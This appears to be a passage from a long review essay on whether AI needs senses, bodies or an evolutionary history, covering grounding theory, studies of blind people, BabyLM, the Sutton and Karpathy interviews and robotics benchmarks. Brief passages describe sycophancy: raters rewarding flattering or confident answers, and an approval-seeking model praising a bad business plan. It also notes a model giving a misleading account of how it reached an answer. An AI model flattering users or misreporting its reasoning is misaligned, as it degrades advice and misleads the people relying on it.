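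Being able to imagine a thinker without senses is weak evidence that anyone could build one. Chalmers himself thinks a human born without any working senses would very likely never develop thought. But given his argument, his opponents must still explain why arithmetic, for example, should depend on sensing.

An LLM is better placed than a pure thinker because it receives text, some of which comes from people who saw the things they described. For example, people saw Barack Obama and wrote about him, and others wrote about what they had read. Chalmers suggests that this chain could be enough for a model's word "Obama" to refer to the man, as it is for people who know him only from newspapers. Hilary Putnam similarly argued that his own word "elm" referred to elms, even though he could not tell an elm from a beech, because other speakers could tell them apart.

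Putnam also described an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail is not a picture of Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him. An LLM is connected to him, since it learned his name from what people wrote about him. But critics can reply that an LLM lacks the intention Putnam had to use "elm" as other people do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the dispute has mixed up five kinds of grounding:

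| Kind | What it connects | Could a text-only model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or inner state with a thing in the world | Disputed |
| Sensorimotor | A word with sights, sounds or movements | No |
| Relational | A word with other words | Yes |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding with another's | Partly, for example by asking what someone meant |
| Epistemic | A word with a store of facts | Yes |

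"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to, solves Harnad's problem of how symbols get their meaning. Harnad's own solution connects words to sensory representations, but those are also inside the system, so he still has to explain what makes them about the world. For the same reason, adding a camera or a body to a model would not guarantee reference, and its words might refer to things without either.

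In their view, reinforcement learning from human ratings can supply the missing connection. If raters reward true answers about Paris, training strengthens the internal states that help the model produce them, so those states exist partly because of facts about the city. The argument's weakness is that raters also reward answers that flatter them or merely sound confident, which would connect the model to their tastes instead. An automatic check, such as running the code a model has written, is less likely to reward a wrong answer.

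A person can refer to something while knowing little about it, as Putnam could refer to elms but could not have picked one out in a park. A text-only system's abilities therefore depend less on whether its words refer than on how much information about the world can be learned from language. People who lack a sense provide some evidence about that.

### What blind and deaf-blind people know

People born blind know much more about how things look than the philosopher John Locke supposed. He thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to describe their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture and colour. The rank correlation between the two groups' sortings, where 1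 means perfect agreement in rank order, was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

Kim and colleagues would have expected the reverse if blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions. Sighted people agreed most on the words for colours and least on the words for shapes, so colours should have been the easiest to learn. The researchers concluded that blind people work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is pink.

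Blind and sighted people did not fully agree in other areas either. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group ranked bears as larger than cows.

Blind people judge colour better when they can reason about why things have the colours they do. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 kinds of object was likely to have. Both groups expected more colours in a fairy-tale book than in an instruction manual, and one blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. Blind participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72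 for other sighted people.

Hauptman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same questions, and its answers correlated at 0.50 with those of both groups. GPT-4's explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", which fits a sighted person's memory but not a model trained only on text. Such explanations are poor evidence of how a model reached its answer.

Deaf-blind children have fewer senses to learn from than blind people do, and their education shows how little contact with things may be enough to start learning a language. Laura Bridgman lost her sight, her hearing and most of her smell and taste to scarlet fever at age two. In 1837 Samuel Gridley Howe began teaching her in Boston by pasting labels in raised letters on objects such as keys and spoons. At first she matched labels to objects by imitation, but she later understood that she could use a label to tell someone else what she had in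 mind. Helen Keller had a similar breakthrough in 1887. She kept confusing "mug" and "water" until her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other.

After Keller had connected some words with touch, she learned many others from books. The psychologist Thomas Cutsforth, who was blind himself, complained in the 1930s that she described sights she could not have experienced, and called such talk "verbalism". Critics now make much the same complaint about LLMs. Keller's case fits Harnad's view that a small vocabulary grounded in the senses can make it possible to learn a large one, but it does not show that words can have meaning without any such grounding.

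### What models recover from text

Ellie Pavlick suggests a more direct test in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*. She would compare models trained only on text with models whose training also connected words to the world. If the two don't measurably differ, she sees little reason to say that grounding matters.

Early studies suggested that language models can learn some of the structure of perception from text. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that distances between colour words inside language models corresponded to distances in a colour space based on human perception better than chance would predict, especially for warm colours. In 2022 Roma Patel and Pavlick prompted GPT-3 with a few examples that linked colour words to numerical colour codes, or words such as "left" to positions in a grid. The largest version could often extend the links to words that weren't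 in the examples. A model that already represents how "left" relates to "right" needs examples of only one of them, much as Harnad's learner needs to connect only part of the dictionary to the senses.

The largest comparison covers far more than colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used existing ratings of about 4,442 English words by 829 people in one survey and 3,500 in another. The seven non-sensory scales included how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Another six asked how much people experience it through a sense, and five asked how much they experience it by moving a part of the body. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini then rated the words. An earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, reported these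 correlations with people's average ratings:

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory scales (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sensory and movement scales (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot or leg movement | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings matched individual people's ratings as closely as those people's ratings matched each other. GPT-4 met this standard on all seven non-sensory scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales. The other three models did not meet it on any sensory or movement scale.

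Xu and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 to training on images. They report that GPT-4 learned from text and images, while GPT-3.5 learned from text alone, and that the improvement was greatest on scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. It explained about 26% when they compared Google's Gemini with the text-only PaLM.

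The case that learning from pictures explains the improvement is weaker than these figures suggest. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in much more than pictures, and Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used as trained only on text. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that better training on text can produce much of the same improvement. They take the result as confirmation that LLMs struggle with the senses and movement. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, call LLMs a powerful tool for separating what language and the senses contribute to concepts. Comparisons between models that differed only in whether they had learned from pictures would be more convincing evidence.

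Low ratings may also understate what the models have learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a recent study in which further training on some of the human sensory and movement ratings substantially improved models' other ratings. Perhaps the models had the information but used the scale differently from people. The original models also answered that they had no body to experience anything with, so Xu and colleagues asked instead how much "human beings" experience each word.

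The models in that study date mostly from 2023, but newer ones still differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 models, two experiments in which people listed the properties that an abstract concept brings to mind, such as feelings or social situations. The models' answers differed consistently from people's, though the gap was smaller when the models rated words instead. The researchers also found features related to bodily, emotional and social experience inside Google's Gemma models, so these models seem to represent some of what they leave out of their lists.

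All these experiments measure how human-like a model's concepts are. A model may underestimate how much people use their legs in connection with "garden" and still give good advice about growing tomatoes. Chalmers reports that versions of GPT-4 with and without vision got very similar scores on standardised tests such as law school exams. Harnad still holds in *Language writ large* that LLMs completely lack sensorimotor grounding, but suggests that regularities in language at a very large scale help explain why they do so well without it.

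### Language and thought

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used evidence from the human brain to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication, not for thought. This raises another objection, that a system trained on language might have learned how people report their thoughts without learning to think.

Part of their evidence comes from people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could no longer tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and calculate both. Similarly, in brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond to sentences respond very little to arithmetic or logic puzzles. Languages also look well suited to communication. For example, common words tend to be short, which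 saves effort.

The men with aphasia had learned arithmetic while they still had language, so their case does not show that thought can develop without it. Deaf children whose parents do not sign tend to learn late that other people can hold false beliefs, which suggests that conversation helps some kinds of thinking develop. Still, there is strong evidence that adults can reason without using language.

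A system trained on language may learn more than the brain's language areas do, because those areas process words and sentences, while text also records calculations, proofs and plans. To predict what comes after "59 − 13 =", a network has to produce 46, whichever part of a human brain would do the subtraction. GPT-5.6 Sol's solution of the cycle double cover conjecture also took more than grammar. Piantadosi himself has argued, with Felix Hill, that LLMs capture important aspects of meaning through the relations between their internal states.

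The separation in the brain does give a reason not to treat fluent language as proof of good reasoning, because a system can have one without the other. In another 2024 article, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues judged that LLMs had nearly mastered the rules of language but were much less reliable at using it to reason about the world. They thought models might need separate parts for language and thought, either designed by engineers or formed during training.

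If people think without words, they may leave some of their thinking out of what they write. Someone who turns a sofa to get it through a doorway rarely describes each step. This could limit a model trained only on text, mainly in the kinds of thinking that people seldom put into words. Pictures, video or practice in a simulation might supply some of what is missing.

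## What evolution gave humans and whether training can replace it

Researchers who expect the lack of an evolutionary history to hold machines back point mainly to four things that natural selection gave humans: brain structure that exists before any learning, the ability to learn quickly from little experience, skill at dealing with other people, and drives such as hunger and curiosity. A machine would have to get these from training or do well without them. Text may leave some of them out, because people seldom write down what they never had to learn.

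### What animals know at birth

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and a colt can walk within hours. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of turtles, which head for the sea after hatching.

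Zador's explanation is that young animals have little time to learn. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the rival's young will die during that month. Learning is useful when the surroundings vary. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

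The best-known theory of what humans know at birth is psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge. She and Katherine Kinzler proposed in 2007 that infants start with separate systems for objects, agents, number and space, and perhaps a fifth for social partners. The object system, for example, represents things as holding together and continuing to exist when out of sight. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched a doll disappear behind a screen and a second doll join it. They looked longer when the screen dropped to show one doll than when it showed two.

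Five-month-olds have had months to learn about objects, so experiments on newly hatched chicks are better evidence that some of this knowledge is innate. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported that when this object disappeared, chicks with almost no experience looked for it behind a screen that could have hidden it rather than one that was too small or lay too flat.

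Fellous and colleagues ask whether AI should also begin with concepts such as space, time and quantity. Built-in concepts might well help, but Zador's explanation suggests a machine could do without them. Chicks need to know about objects at once to survive their first day, but a neural network can spend its first month of training making mistakes without any risk to its survival.

### Rules instead of a wiring list

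The genome is far too small to list the connections in a human brain. Zador's estimate goes roughly like this:

- The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections.
- Picking out one target cell among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits.
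- A full list would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes.

A list of every connection in the human brain would be about 600,000 times too big for the human genome, even if the whole genome were used to describe the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could hold such a list. Zador calls the limit in larger animals the "genomic bottleneck" and concludes that their genomes must contain rules for wiring a brain. A rule can be much shorter than its result. For example, "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) adds that evolution can copy and reuse the genetic instructions for a module that already works.

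Evolution's contribution may be hard to copy even though the human genome holds only about three quarters of a gigabyte. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, takes up about 140 gigabytes. But short instructions can be very hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can be very hard to guess. They also need something to carry them out. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to the compressed code inside an image-generating network, which is useless without the rest of the network. The genome likewise needs a living cell and a growing embryo.

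But engineers do not have to find the same rules. They have already given some networks a useful inductive bias, which is a tendency, present before training, to favor some patterns over others. In a convolutional network, which engineers based partly on the visual cortex, the same small pattern detector scans every part of a picture, so the network does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

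In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" could give a network abilities before training. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. They also trained a second network, the "genome", which was 322 times smaller, to generate those weights from labels for each pair of artificial neurons. A new network with the generated weights got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and about 98% after full training.

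Apart from the head start, the compressed weights did not make later learning faster. When the researchers switched from digits to pictures of clothing, the network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Transfer worked better between two sets of colour photographs, with only the early layers coming from the small network. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a small genome can carry specific abilities, but only weakly supports Zador's hope that a bottleneck would help networks learn quickly in general.

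Zador also argued in 2019 that only a machine structured like a brain could match people, because what we call general intelligence is a specialised set of human skills. He gave the language and reasoning of a four-year-old as examples of what networks could not do. Language models, whose architecture only loosely resembles a brain, have since made the language part of that claim out of date.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

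Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. That is roughly 11 trillion words, at three quarters of a word per token. Recordings of American families suggest that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or at most about 84 million by the age of twelve. Llama 3's training data therefore contained more than 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by that age.

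This ratio exaggerates how much better children are at learning. A child also has eyes, hands, people who respond and a brain shaped by evolution. Zador points out that training a network has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, so he suggests "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". Llama 3 also learned a great deal that no twelve-year-old knows. A better test is to give a network only as much language as a child gets and see what it learns.

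Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have competed to train the best language model on at most 10 million words, or at most 100 million in a separate contest. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the aims are to find more efficient training methods and to make experiments on models more informative about people. One of the main tests presents sentence pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

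In the first year, the winner of the 100-million-word contest scored higher overall than Llama 2, which was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. In the second, the best entry combined two training methods, predicting the next word and filling in hidden ones. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on the general language tests in the 10-million-word contest learned by filling in hidden words and adapted which words to hide during training. For 2026, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues added a contest covering English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

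These results are good evidence that a network can learn most of English grammar from as many words as a child encounters, without inheriting any grammar, but they do not show that it learns as a child does. The networks are allowed to go through their text ten times and use unlimited computing power, and the organisers found in 2024 that entries using more computing power tended to do better. Much of the text is also more bookish than what a toddler hears. Grammar is only part of what children learn, and no network trained on only 100 million words can plan a birthday party as well as a twelve-year-old can.

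Adding pictures to training text has helped less than the arguments about grounding might suggest. No entry in the 2024 contest for models that learn from both text and images beat the organisers' baseline models. Earlier that year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues came closer to a real childhood by training a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with what people said nearby. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had learned some word meanings from about 1% of one child's waking hours, with no built-in concept of an object.

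People also keep learning throughout their lives. When engineers train a network on something new, it can lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain divides learning between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, and the cortex, which changes slowly. LLMs have no equivalent of the hippocampus in their weights, though they can use new information while it stays in the prompt.

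Patel calculates that Llama 3's weights store about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while the model sets aside 320 kilobytes of temporary memory for each token in its prompt, about 35 million times as much. This difference helps explain why a model answers questions about a chapter better when the chapter is in its prompt. But the ratio overstates how much more the model learns from a prompt, because a single token can't supply 320 kilobytes of new information.

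### A substitute for evolution

In the same interview, Karpathy says that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, a skill it cannot have learned by trial and error. Engineers do not know how to rerun evolution, so they train networks to imitate documents from the internet. He calls this "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which a model can learn more.

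Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way to acquire knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining gives a model both facts and general procedures, such as working out a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. He thinks the facts may get in the way, because models rely on them when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core". Patel's contrast also understates what evolution provides, since the chicks' behaviour suggests that it supplies some knowledge of the world along with the ability to learn.

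Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks that imitating people is the wrong place to start. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He argues that an animal with a goal can act, see what happens and correct its beliefs, while a language model learns what a person would say next and gets no feedback from the world on whether that was right. Sutton would rather understand a squirrel, because he thinks that would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

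His description fits pretraining much better than the training that follows. When a model writes a program that fails a test, it gets feedback on something other than human approval. Patel cited models trained to solve olympiad problems, and Sutton answered that mathematics is different because its rules are known in advance, whereas an agent has to discover how the physical world works. This difference limits what success in mathematics can prove, but it does not show that a model that began with text cannot later learn from experience. Patel later argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other.

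Sutton also appeals to the history of AI. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" observed that methods built on human knowledge had repeatedly lost to methods that made better use of growing computing power. He says that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get stuck, but admits that they could in principle switch to learning from experience, so his objection is about what researchers are likely to do and doesn't establish a limit on machines.

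By 2026 Sutton was calling language models an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". His main complaint was now that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. He has founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, and he says such an agent could exist entirely on the internet. So even Sutton, a critic of LLMs, does not think intelligence requires a human evolutionary history or a physical body.

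In June 2026, Richard Sutton also said that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it imitates its training data and cannot evaluate its own output (The Indian Express, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's AI models*). By the following month, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which refutes his claim as a general statement. He could still argue that mathematics is a special case.

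### Inheriting evolution through text

Language models may not need to repeat human evolution, because they learn from its products. In the Sutton interview, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to find the seal, make the bait and prepare the meat safely, and nobody could work all of this out alone. People developed the method over many generations, each copying its elders and making small changes, a process Henrich calls cultural evolution. Sutton accepted the account but considered it a small addition to trial and error.

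Imitation can't play only a small part in explaining why people build rockets and squirrels do not. The human brain has probably changed little in the last 10,000 years, while human abilities have changed enormously. Sutton said that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning, but it seems to be unusually strong in people. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, including some useless steps. When the box was transparent and they could see which steps were useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip those steps, while the children usually copied them. Copying every step wastes effort on a simple box, but it helps people get food from seals, where the reason for a step may not be obvious.

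Text also passes on some results of biological evolution. People write about what they notice, fear and want, so a model can learn that heights frighten people without being afraid of falling. But writers rarely mention what every reader has known since birth or infancy, such as the fact that a cup still exists when it is hidden behind a teapot.

### If evolution could do it

Evolution also provides an argument that machines can succeed. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a short version in 2010:

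1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Therefore, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine two ways to defend the second premise. One is that engineers might rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ nerve cells are alive at any time, roughly a tenth of them in insects. Even a very simple simulation of one cell takes about 1,000 operations a second, so simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take 10²⁵ × 1,000 × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputers of the mid-2020s perform about 10¹⁸. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since natural selection also worked on many traits unrelated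 to intelligence, such as immune systems, but nobody knows whether this would save enough computation.

The more promising defence is that if a blind process like evolution could produce intelligence, doing so cannot be extremely hard for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom object that evolution may have succeeded only through extraordinary luck. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone intelligent enough to wonder how likely that was would still live on a planet where it had happened. Because of this observation selection effect, we may learn little from our own existence about how hard intelligence was to produce.

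Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours theories with more observers. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you see your room number, so the two effects cancel out and heads and tails are equally likely.

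The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument, since far more observers would exist if intelligence evolved easily. But it does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, and it also implies that anyone who gives any chance to there being infinitely many observers should be certain of it. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so we need other evidence.

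The timing of human evolution is evidence about how many unlikely steps it required. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in order by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets where intelligence appears within the habitable period *T*, the share where it appears by time *t* is therefore roughly (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, about a fifth of such planets would produce intelligence as early as Earth did, but with a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would. Human evolution therefore probably didn't require hundreds of hard steps, though it could have required a few that were each extremely unlikely.

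Convergent evolution is another clue. Crows and octopuses became clever independently, and humans would be here to ask the question even if neither had. This suggests that evolving clever animals from simple nervous systems was not extremely hard, but it is weaker evidence about how hard it was to evolve nerve cells or to get from clever animals to human abilities. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not destroy it.

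The effect does not weaken the first premise, because however lucky evolution was, it shows that a physical process can produce human intelligence. Engineers who train a network on human writing are also not repeating evolution's search, so they may not need the same luck. Similarly, someone can copy a winning chess game without being as good as the player who won it. Experiments on AI systems, rather than arguments about natural selection, are needed to find out whether a network trained this way can also solve new problems.

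### Minds without evolved drives

Natural selection gave animals fear, anger, disgust, curiosity, play, and strong urges towards status and reproduction. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy contrasts this with training, which rewards a language model for imitating text, completing tasks and pleasing users. An animal may die if it fails badly at any one of many tasks. Karpathy thinks models' abilities are so uneven partly because they don't face that threat when they fail at a task such as counting the letters in a word.

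A system with no goals would do badly on Sutton's definition of intelligence and on Legg and Hutter's, but neither definition requires the goals to come from evolution. A chess program selects moves that help it win, without any desire for status. Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a machine without human drives might have different goals and still achieve them as well as people achieve theirs.

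Curiosity is harder to dismiss, because it affects how much an agent learns. An agent that works only on assigned problems will miss whatever nobody thought to assign. Engineers have tried rewarding agents for reaching situations they cannot yet predict. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues showed that such an agent could get through part of a Super Mario level without any reward from the game. In a later experiment, a similar agent in a maze found a television showing random pictures and stayed in front of it, because it could never predict the next one. People usually lose interest in pure noise. A useful substitute for an evolved drive may therefore take a lot of tuning, though these experiments give no reason to think it impossible.

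Social ability does not obviously depend on having social drives. Much of human intelligence goes into working out what allies and rivals believe, which mattered to our ancestors because other people could share food with them or kill them. Training a language model to predict what characters in stories will say rewards some of the same skill, even though the model has nothing to gain or lose from the characters' relationships.

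Different drives can still affect performance. A model that has learned to seek approval may praise a bad business plan, which makes its advice worse however much it knows about business. People make the same mistake when they fear their boss. Developers can change what they reward in the next round of training, whereas natural selection would take many generations to reduce that fear in people.

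## Perception and movement

Writers seldom describe how they see a cup or pick it up, and for decades computers were bad at such tasks. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but could not perceive things or move around as well as a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die young. Natural selection gave the brain large, highly optimised systems for these skills. They work outside awareness, so catching a ball feels easy. He estimated that abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are still poor at it, so it feels hard even if it takes much less computation than catching a ball.

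Brooks's argument from the history of life also relied on the idea that older skills are harder to reproduce in machines, but there are exceptions. Vision is far older than language, yet neural networks matched people on a standard test of labelling photographs in 2015, years before any program could hold a good conversation.

Nobody has measured the paradox systematically either, which would take a representative list of tasks, each rated for how hard people and machines find it. The paradox may instead reflect which problems researchers choose to work on. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Across all 100, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. But researchers lose interest in tasks that are easy for both and avoid those that look hopeless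 for both. In the 50 tasks that remain, whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. Moravec may still be right that people underestimate how much computation seeing requires, but his paradox is not an established law.

### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun argues that language models fall behind children because text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he compared the amounts of data:

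- A large LLM trains on about 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
- The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. At 10 bytes a second each, they have delivered about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

By this count, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the LLM. In later talks LeCun assumed only 1 byte a second per fibre and a larger training set, which put both amounts at about 10¹⁴ bytes. The lower rate is more realistic. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, which is a little over 1 byte per fibre.

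Much of this data is also repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. LeCun considers this repetition useful because a learner can predict what comes next only if the world has some regularity. That is a fair point, but the repetition also makes the byte count a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

People blind from birth are a good test of the comparison. The ears send signals to the brain through about 60,000 nerve fibres, and touch uses roughly 230,000. If each fibre carries 1 byte a second, a blind four-year-old has received about 1.7 × 10¹³ bytes, an eighth of what a sighted child has received and about a sixth of the LLM's training data in LeCun's later comparison. Yet children whose only disability is blindness usually develop normal intelligence, and as adults they know a lot about how things look. Human intelligence therefore does not require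 a huge amount of visual data. LeCun's argument is stronger about the kind of data than about the amount, because a blind child handles cups and towels every day, while a text-only model has at most been trained on descriptions of them.

### Robots in factories and homes

In November 2026 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI system that turns pictures and instructions into robot movements. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot in which the system controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time.

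How good a 96% success rate is depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is a whole tray, one tray in 25 will contain a mistake. If it is a single bracket and a tray holds 20, more than half of the trays will. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. His colleague Carolina Parada says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy on particular tasks and the ability to do many. The system also runs on remote servers, which delays its responses.

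The factory result covers one task, for which the developers had spent several weeks on extra training. Scores for the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, varied widely between tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the model unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%, perhaps because installing one also requires lining up the thread. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts. DeepMind says success rates in the laboratory have since risen by between 30% and 100%, depending on the task, but even doubling the score for installing a bulb would bring it to only 72%.

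Robots have much less experience of handling objects than people do. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 learned from demonstrations, thousands of simulated trials based on filmed scenes, and touch data covering 5,000 hours of handling objects. Those 5,000 hours are less than a third of the time a four-year-old has been awake.

The robotics company Figure tested how much a lack of data matters. It trained two networks of the same design to control its humanoid robot, using the same data on three household chores. One started from random weights, while the other had first learned from a large dataset of human behaviour. According to Леви's *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, people supply this data by filming everyday activities with a phone app and wearable cameras.

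The robot then had to collect 13 to 15 toys, fold towels or make a bed in homes that were not in its training data. Partial successes counted as failures, as did attempts in which a person had to step in for safety. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that the network succeeded in 9% of attempts without the human data and 56% with it. The robot's body was the same in both cases, so recordings of other bodies supplied much of what it had lacked.

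Practice in simulation is another source of data. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes a system that controlled a real robot playing football, after it had trained on drills based on human movement and played more than 140 years of simulated football. A child needs far less practice, but a computer can run many simulated matches at once, so a machine can become skilled even if it learns inefficiently.

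### Language models in a robot body

Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) compares LLMs to sophisticated calculators for words and rejects Turing's idea that conversation without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence. Another way to test LLMs is to have them control a robot. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine general-purpose models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

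The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra was perfect on four of the ten tasks:

- walking to a goal without moving any packages
- playing a given melody on a toy piano
- adding a number on an abacus
- fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor

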